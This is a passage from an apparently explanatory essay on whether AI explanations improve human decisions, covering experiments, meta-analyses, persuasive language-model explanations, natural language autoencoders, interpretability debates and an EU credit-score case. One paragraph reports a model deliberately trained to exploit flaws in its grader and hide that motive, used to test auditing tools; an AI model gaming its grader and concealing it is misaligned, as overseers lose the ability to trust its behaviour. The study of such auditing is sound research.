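The estimates can also be too low. A radiologist who looks at the original X-ray may notice a detail that the grouping has removed, and so do better than the estimated maximum. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments show people the grouped versions, but an experiment with composite X-rays would tell a hospital less about how its radiologists work. Doctors may also know things that no model receives, such as how ill a patient looks. The researchers therefore check whether an ideal agent would do better if it had people's decisions in addition to the model's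 inputs, and raise the maximum if it would.

An explanation may also matter for reasons the utility leaves out. One reader of Hullman's blog post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The calculation would count this as a worse decision, though she might have good reasons for it. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover explanations whose value lies outside the stated decision problem.

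## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether an explanation improves decisions, because a calculation can only show how much it might help. They usually ask some people to make a set of decisions alone, others with a model's output, and others with the output and an explanation. The difference in performance between the last two groups is the explanation's behavioural value. In a *two-step* version, each person decides alone, sees the model's output and then decides again, so researchers can tell when the model changed someone's mind.

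### What counts as an improvement

Suppose loan officers assess 100 files, and the model is right on 80 of them:

| | Follow the model when it is right | Follow the model when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | – | – | 70 |
| Officers with the output | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Officers with the output and an explanation | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 77 |
| Model alone | – | – | 80 |

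The officers who see the explanation make three more correct decisions than those who don't, but they catch only 5 of the model's 20 mistakes, while the others catch 10. Like the people who saw random heatmaps on hotel reviews, they score higher because they follow a good model more often. If the model were right on only 60 files and the officers followed it at the same rates, the explanation would lower their score from 68 to 64. Researchers therefore measure overreliance separately from accuracy. Some also measure time, since even a helpful explanation takes time to read.

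The officers with an explanation do better than officers alone but worse than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement over the person alone *augmentation*. They reserve *synergy*, which other researchers call *complementary performance*, for cases where a person with a model does better than either alone. Augmentation may be enough if the law or ethics requires a person to decide. But a lender who cared only about accuracy would make more correct decisions by using this model without the officers.

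### When the model is no better than the person

Many early studies found that explanations helped, but in settings where the model was much better than the people using it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight such studies and argue that in every one the model would have done better alone. In one of them, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judging the fat content of food were right 68% of the time with the model's output and 74% when they also saw explanations, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. In a medical example, people predicted hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) with a score of 0.66 alone and 0.78 with help, while the model scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

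People have little chance to correct a model that makes far fewer mistakes than they do. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. It was right on 84% of 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, and on 65% of 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. Hullman and colleagues later reanalysed the review task. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and analysed the responses of about 100 in each condition. People who classified reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

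The comparison group saw only the model's answer and its confidence, such as 63%. Other groups also saw one of several kinds of explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the model's answer, or towards both possible answers. An *adaptive* version highlighted words for the other answer only when the model's confidence was low. One of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand, in case LIME's explanations were not good enough. For LSAT questions, the researchers wrote short arguments or adapted them from a test-preparation book.

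On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's output and confidence were right 89% of the time, which is complementary performance because it beat both baselines. Adding an explanation of the model's answer gave 88%. With the model's help, people also beat both baselines on the other two tasks, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the output and confidence on any of the three.

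For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, opposite effects that can't be seen in the averages. For book reviews, however, the explanations helped people when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. They could learn this quickly because they found out after every review whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

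The explanations looked more helpful in people's opinions than in their scores. In the beer-review task, 70% of people shown the adaptive, hand-picked explanations found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence.

In these experiments, explanations improved decisions little beyond what a confidence score alone achieved. This is a harder test than comparing them with a bare prediction, so an explanation may still help someone who sees only "positive" or "negative". But most models can easily produce a confidence score, and a developer who has one needs another reason to add an explanation.

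### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 *meta-analysis* combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments had several conditions, so together they produced 370 *effect sizes*, or measured differences. Later papers sometimes confuse the number of effect sizes with the number of experiments. Hullman and colleagues, for example, describe the analysis as covering 370 studies.

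The effect size is Hedges' *g*, which makes it possible to compare experiments that score people differently. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (average score with the model − average score in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

A *g* of 0.5 means that two averages differ by half a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much scores vary. People with a model did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the model alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

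The second average combines very different cases. When people alone were better than the model, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.46). When the model alone was better, the combination did worse than the model (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and a model with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People classifying bird images were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the model. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the model, which was still below the model's 73%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it.

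Vaccaro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in results between experiments with explanations and those without. They conclude that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide the work between people and models. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the two groups of experiments may have differed in many other ways, and the analysis groups good explanations with bad ones. Bansal and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the effect of an explanation because they kept everything else the same.

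In October 2026, the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a new analysis in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

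In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments and did not correct for the number of tests. The larger improvements could also arise because explanations persuade people to more often follow an AI that performs better than they do, as with the loan officers in the table above. The analysis reports no similar link between explanations and synergy.

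### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the model's output is correct. Suppose a model predicts that a maze has a solution. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model highlights a path, the person can trace it and see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person can then catch the model's mistakes and spend time only on the mazes it got wrong, so the two together may do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

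Many problems in computer science are slow to solve but have solutions that are fast to check. However, this quick check may work for only one of the possible answers. If a model says that a maze has no way through, highlighting a path can't prove it, because even if that path crosses a wall, another might not.

Most explanations don't let users check whether the model's output is correct. For example, a feature attribution might show a loan officer that a model rejected an applicant mainly because of missed payments. The officer can check that the applicant missed payments, but not whether they would have defaulted. If the attribution matches what the officer already believes, it may just make a wrong output more convincing.

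Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people check the model's output. In all five where the explanations did, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, two of them from Bansal and colleagues. In those three, people achieved it with only the model's output and confidence, without an explanation.

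*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is one of the five and suggests why the effort of checking matters. A highlighted path saves little effort in an easy maze but much more in a hard one. Another of the five involved answering factual questions, where a model can show the sentence from a trusted source that contains its answer.

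The pattern is striking, but the studies' results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, which makes borderline cases hard to classify. A better test would have researchers rate how far each explanation in a new set allows checking, before anyone runs the experiments.

Hullman and colleagues reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They argue that an explanation can be useful without directly revealing the right answer, because people can combine it with other information. Suppose a bank tells its loan officers that a model often misjudges self-employed applicants. This doesn't verify any single output, but an officer who knows a lot about small businesses now knows when to rely on that knowledge, and may make better decisions.

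People can benefit from an explanation without using it to check the answer, so the objection is right on that point. But part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Fok and Weld ask whether people with a model do better than both the person alone and the model alone, while Hullman and colleagues count any improvement in people's decisions. The heatmaps that helped people spot fake hotel reviews meet only Hullman and colleagues' standard, because the model alone was still far more accurate.

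### Persuasive explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how such arguments affected university students. One hundred students solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape. Another 80 answered LSAT questions. Each student saw ten difficult items, chosen so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. Each condition had 20 students.

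On the puzzles, seeing the model's answer helped a lot, but adding written explanations, heatmaps or the model's probability for each possible answer led to no significant further gain. On the LSAT, students with a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, well above the model's 60%. They did better than students who saw probabilities or experts' explanations, and corrected more of the model's mistakes.

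Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits an LSAT question, which is itself about a written argument, while a student given a description of shapes has to translate it back into a picture. The model's probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, because it was often very confident in its wrong answers. The two tasks used different models and explanations, so the experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

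The LSAT result fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them, since a student can compare each step of an argument with the question. But Fok and Weld classified the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as impossible to verify. In that experiment, a researcher wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a gap that an attentive reader can find. If so, whether people can check an answer depends on the particular explanation as well as the task, which makes it hard for a developer to predict.

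The first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, from April 2026, drew a much stronger conclusion. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), that version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". People corrected only 16.2% of the model's mistakes when they saw a written explanation, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities. With 20 people and four mistakes each, that is about 13 and 30 corrections out of 80.

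A revision on August 18 changed the title and removed the word "persuasion". It found no statistically significant differences between the four kinds of support (*p* = 0.055) and concluded that no single kind works for everything. The *p*-value means that if all four worked equally well, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 5.5% of the time. Probabilities may well be better than explanations for these puzzles, but 20 people per group are too few to be sure.

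Another of their studies gives little support to the original claim. Twenty-seven students solved puzzles in stages, seeing the model's answer and then either a written explanation or a heatmap. The researchers looked at cases where a student had first disagreed with the model. When the model was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time after seeing its answer, and this rate was exactly the same after they saw the explanation. Confidence seemed to matter more, since students adopted the model's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were most sure.

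Other experiments did find that explanations persuade people whether or not the model is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower, and fewer of them outperformed the model. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Advice with reasons may have led them to worse decisions than a plain recommendation did, so the problem may not be limited to students and online volunteers.

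Explanations seem to cause less overreliance when people have something to compare them with. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could consult the evidence themselves, and explanations did not increase overreliance. Many participants used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

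### People who skip explanations

All these experiments give people explanations, but people may not read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 online participants to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then predicted again. Some also saw a feature attribution, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

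To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers included a hidden instruction in one of the explanations to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown it, 87% did not follow it. Some may have read the instruction and been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong, but in 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation.

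Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%, and people who decided quickly did no worse, so they weren't just clicking at random. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. People may reasonably skip the reasons for something they already believe, but they will then miss any sign that they and the AI are both wrong.

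When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. For people with no previous experience of AI who saw text explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%, so the text persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong. People with AI experience were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 51% and 37%. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers planned them after seeing the data and tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different model.

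Spillner and colleagues' results make it harder to interpret an experiment in which an explanation has no effect, because the explanation may have been useless or people may not have read it. Making people read everything would show how useful an explanation can be, but it would provide weaker evidence of what happens at work.

Some people avoid explanations because of what they might learn. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. According to the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants chose whether to approve two loans or only one. Only some participants' pay depended on whether the loans were repaid.

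Participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or not white, even though following the recommendation would have maximised profit. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the predictions and avoid the explanations. According to a *Harvard Business Review* article republished in Spanish by Infobae, participants often chose not to know why the AI considered one applicant riskier than another.

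Participants seem to have avoided the explanations more to escape a moral conflict than to save the effort of reading. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. Chan calls the avoidance wilful ignorance. A person who never learns that a recommendation depends on race can follow it, collect the bonus and not feel responsible.

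In a second experiment, Chan measured how much people would pay for explanations. Participants undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through how they would act on each possible explanation. If a bank makes explanations optional, its loan officers may therefore rarely open them, but the bank can't conclude from this that the explanations are worthless.

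Whether the explanations improved decisions in this experiment depends on which outcomes are valued, because overriding a profitable but discriminatory recommendation is a mistake only if the lender's profit is all that matters.

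## Where the three standards disagree, and who defends each

Suppose a model assesses 100 loan applications, 70 from employees and 30 from self-employed people. It is right about all the employees but only 10 of the self-employed, so it is right on 80 files. Without an explanation, loan officers can predict 60% of its outputs, and they follow its recommendations. The lender tries three explanations:

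- A *short rule* gives the same output as the model on 85% of files. Officers apply it perfectly, so they predict 85% of the model's outputs.
- A *full rule list* matches the model on every file, but it is so long that officers make mistakes when applying it. They predict only 70% of the outputs.
- A *note* warns that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants. It doesn't describe how the model works, and officers still predict 60% of the outputs.

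Officers who read either set of rules keep following the model and make 80 correct decisions. Officers who read the note follow the model for employees but judge the self-employed themselves, with 60% accuracy. They make 70 + 18 = 88 correct decisions.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Outputs predicted correctly | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 80 |
| Short rule | 85% | **85%** | 80 |
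| Full rule list | **100%** | 70% | 80 |
| Note | Gives no outputs to compare | 60% | **88** |

The note helps only because the officers judge self-employed applicants better than the model does. If they were right about fewer than 10 of the 30, they would do better to ignore the note. The lender could also write the note from a record of past mistakes, without knowing how the model works. If the lender followed Rudin's advice and replaced the model with a short, readable rule, fidelity and comprehension would no longer conflict, but the rule could still be wrong about self-employed applicants.

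### Studies that compared the standards

A higher fidelity score doesn't seem to mean that an explanation helps people understand a model better. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online workers to test six kinds of heatmap, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model. Participants studied some images with the model's outputs, either with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs for new images with no heatmap to help them. The researchers call their measure "utility", but it measures comprehension:

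utility = accuracy after studying explanations ÷ accuracy after studying without them

One model distinguished huskies from wolves by looking at the background. The best heatmaps for it had a utility of 1.34, and by the last session people who had studied them correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for people who hadn't. A second model sorted leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and the best heatmaps for it had a utility of 1.13. The technique that tied for last on the huskies tied for first on the leaves. A third model often confused two species of fox, and no heatmap helped people predict its outputs.

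Colin and colleagues measured the fidelity of heatmaps with a test that removes the highlighted pixels. Heatmaps with higher scores were, if anything, slightly less helpful. The evidence is limited because it comes from only 18 combinations of technique and task, six of them from the fox task, and because removal tests are an unreliable measure of fidelity. Some fidelity probably matters, because on the husky task a heatmap unrelated to the model had a utility of 0.95, lower than any of the real heatmaps.

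The researchers suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influence a model's output but not what the model detects there. If a heatmap highlights an animal's ears, people still don't know whether the model is responding to their shape, their width or something else. A complete list of the model's parameters would include this information, but nobody could use it.

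Fidelity may matter less when people only have to judge whether an output is correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people images with a model's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap calculated from the model, and others saw three similar images from its training data. Another group saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object in any picture.

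| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct on general images | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from the model (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from the model (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The unrelated heatmap can't have had any fidelity, yet people who saw it did about as well on general images as people who saw the real ones. On dog breeds, they did significantly better than people who saw one of the real heatmaps.

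The model was wrong on two thirds of these images, some of which the researchers had altered to fool it. When they used only unaltered images and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, similar images gave the best result on dog breeds, 82.9%. An explanation can therefore work best in ordinary use but poorly when the model is often wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked three automatic scores that developers use to compare heatmaps. The highest correlation between any score and people's accuracy was 0.22. But the scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box that a person drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than fidelity. A faithful heatmap of the husky model would highlight the background and get a low score.

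A test of comprehension can also miss differences that affect decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues used a simulated AI that judged with 75% accuracy whether plates of food were high in fat. It explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, people made their own judgements with its help, and 65 of them saw explanations.

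| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** correct | 64% | 64% |
| **Predicting the AI:** preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the food:** correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| **Judging the food:** correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| **Judging the food:** preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

A developer who relied on the prediction test would have had no reason to choose one explanation over the other. Asking people which they preferred after they had judged the food would have led the developer to choose the ingredients, even though that explanation made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

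Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but can easily ignore the explanation when making their own decision. In a follow-up, 11 people talked through their reasoning while judging the food. Eight preferred the similar plates, as did most people in the prediction experiment, possibly because talking made them pay attention.

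The prediction test may also have been a poor measure of comprehension. People could see the true fat content of each plate, so they could have matched about 75% of the AI's answers just by giving the true ones. Their average of 64% suggests that many found the task confusing.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a technique that it trains with a measure related to fidelity but also tests for usefulness. A *natural language autoencoder* translates a language model's internal state, a long list of activations, into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model. The *verbaliser* reads the internal state at one word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to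 recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this possible and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The score is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average state)

The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

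Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does. For example, "the applicant who came in on Tuesday with a red umbrella" might let a loan officer find the right file, but it contains nothing about the applicant's finances. The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same even as reconstruction improved. They recommend looking for themes that recur over several words and not trusting individual details.

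Some evidence links the descriptions to what the model does next. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit rhymes in the description to mouse rhymes, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the couplet to fit the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made Claude less likely to choose the answer that its instructions had said would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a state affects the output, but say it could represent an instruction or a tendency instead of a belief.

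The technique also did fairly well in a practical test. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then investigated why the model behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. When the agents had no access to the model's training data, those with the technique found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, and those without it less than 3% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). But when agents could search the early training documents that described the flaws, searching worked well and the technique's descriptions added no benefit, so the value of an explanation depends on what else the investigator can use.

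Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked 12 training runs on a small open model. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Between rounds 100 and 500, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and which technique the model had used to solve a maths problem. Other results, such as how often the descriptions revealed a secret word, also kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser may drop information that would help an auditor in favour of details that help reconstruction, such as quotations from the text.

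Rewarding true claims isn't a complete solution either. When Bazzani and Mossing did this briefly at the end of training, the descriptions became more accurate without losing much else, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A vague description can avoid falsehood by saying very little. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change the reward for reconstruction instead. Their method estimates the range of internal states that would fit a description, rather than a single one, and rewards the verbaliser when the real state is likely under that estimate. They report that this keeps the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of false claims and bad writing.

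Tools of this kind have also failed a test of comprehension. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools that read a model's internal states could help predict how it would respond to a changed prompt. None led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone, although similar tools had helped in audits. When the change did affect the model's behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. An auditor can use a vague hint as a lead, but someone predicting the effect of a change needs to know whether what the hint mentions affects the model's behaviour.

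### Usefulness as the goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or one that doesn't discriminate. If a lender can achieve that another way, such as by testing its outcomes statistically, insisting on interpretability rules out a good solution. Oliver Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also treats explanations as means, and judges them by what needs explaining, to whom and why. His account doesn't always favour usefulness for decisions, because some people's goal is to understand the model.

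Hullman and colleagues judge explanations only by whether they improve decisions. They criticise both fidelity and users' ability to predict a model's output as proxies that have little to do with what people use explanations for. The results on dog breeds and fatty food support this view, as does the meta-analysis that found no clear benefit from adding explanations.

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have had a similar debate. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on specific tasks. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

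The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. A talk summarised in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which a simple adjustment to the model's internal state worked better than more complicated techniques.

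Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by how *actionable* it is. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. They ask how precisely researchers have specified the action and how well they have tested it. They also want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt or retraining the model, which often control language models better than interpretability methods do. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, about 22% of the papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

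Their best argument is that practical use can show whether an explanation is true. Suppose researchers say that one part of a model controls the tone of its reviews. If changing that part alters the tone but not the facts, their explanation is probably right. But usefulness is evidence of truth only when a false explanation would probably have failed. Random heatmaps helped people spot fake hotel reviews, so a better score on that task is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Orgad and colleagues therefore keep fidelity and comprehension as separate requirements.

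Google DeepMind's team measures progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for safety goals that it can't test directly. Buçinca and colleagues use the same term for tasks in which people predict an AI's answers, and they found that these tasks were a poor guide to people's decisions. Proxy tasks for the safety of future systems might be a poor guide too, and researchers can't check them against systems that don't exist yet.

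### Understanding as a goal in itself

David Bau, whose laboratory studies the insides of language models, replied to the pragmatic view with a story about glassmaking. By 1600, craftsmen in Murano were making spectacle lenses, which were very useful. Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were too far away to see with the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

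Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues that AI gives people a second example of intelligence that they can take apart, and that researchers should use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. A false explanation is worthless for this purpose even if it is helpful, and a true one has little value if nobody understands it. Bau considers research that helps people learn from AI even more important than pure science. For example, Schut and colleagues found new ideas about chess inside the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

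A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped the telescope would help answer his long-standing questions about the heavens. Bau agreed and revised the essay. This brings Bau closer to Nanda's team, which accepts curiosity-driven research but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then testing the result on a specific task. Orgad and colleagues also accept exploratory work, and cite an early study of how language models store information that later helped researchers edit facts inside them. They ask only that the field as a whole keep track of what its findings make possible.

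Galileo's story also supports the pragmatists in one respect. The senators could check what they saw by waiting for the ships to arrive, so the telescope had passed a practical test before anyone had to trust what it showed of Jupiter. A technique for reading a model's internal state needs similar tests on known cases before researchers use it to draw conclusions about belief or thought. But we can't use the story to decide how much time researchers should spend following their curiosity, because people remember Galileo and forget those whose curiosity led nowhere.

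### What usefulness can leave out

Suppose a self-employed applicant's file wrongly records two missed payments. The model rejects the application because of them, and the loan officer, who has read the note, reviews the file and agrees. The note has improved the lender's decisions overall, but it can't help this applicant find the error. The full rule list could help, if somebody helped the applicant follow it. The short rule might include the missed payments, or it might give a reason the model never used, and the applicant would then check the wrong record. To contest a decision, people need an explanation that is faithful to their own case and understandable to them.

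Defenders of usefulness can reply that the applicant also has to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds, so a faithful explanation is valuable because it leads to better appeals. This reply works well when the applicant is disputing a false record, because the facts can be checked. It works less well when the applicant thinks the rule itself is unfair, because Hullman and colleagues' method needs a true state to score decisions against. The value they calculate would also be tiny if hardly anyone appealed, but someone who thinks every refused applicant is owed the real reason would not accept that as grounds for withholding it.

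Unforeseen cases are a different problem, because researchers can only measure usefulness on tasks they have thought of. Suppose the lender's model gives heavy weight to how long applicants have held their current job. After mass layoffs, it might refuse many reliable employees who have just found new work. Officers who know only that the model is bad at judging the self-employed would still trust it about employees. Someone who understood the full rule list could predict the problem.

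Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem that nobody had thought to test for. An early version of Claude sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a Russian speaker, despite the English message. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They doubt they would have thought to ask the right question with a more specific tool.

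Fidelity and comprehension don't guarantee that people will anticipate new problems. The doctor who could calculate every pneumonia score still didn't foresee what would happen to asthma patients. Most prediction tests use cases similar to the ones people have already studied. When circumstances change, people can reason from an explanation of the model's method, but they also need to know about the new circumstances.

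Accountability requires that someone can check how a model reached its decisions, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Orgad and colleagues think interpretability should make such oversight cheaper and easier for non-experts to follow. They acknowledge that researchers mostly can't yet verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read that a tool reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat the tool's text as testimony, or treat the absence of anything suspicious as proof that the model has done nothing wrong.

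The audit of the model with a hidden motive shows why the second mistake would be serious. A tool that finds such a motive 15% of the time is useful to an investigator, who can check each lead by other means. But suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

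## What the law says an affected person must be able to understand

A refused applicant rarely gets to choose between a short rule, a full rule list and some other kind of explanation, so what they receive depends largely on what the law entitles them to. In the European Union, the most detailed account of that entitlement comes from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

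### A credit score in Vienna

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing further. What it had already disclosed included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK couldn't understand from this how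 the agency had arrived at her score.

The ruling was final, but the agency provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert said this included the data used about CK, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

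According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but she had lost the contract because of an assessment that found the opposite. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to include.

### What the Court of Justice required

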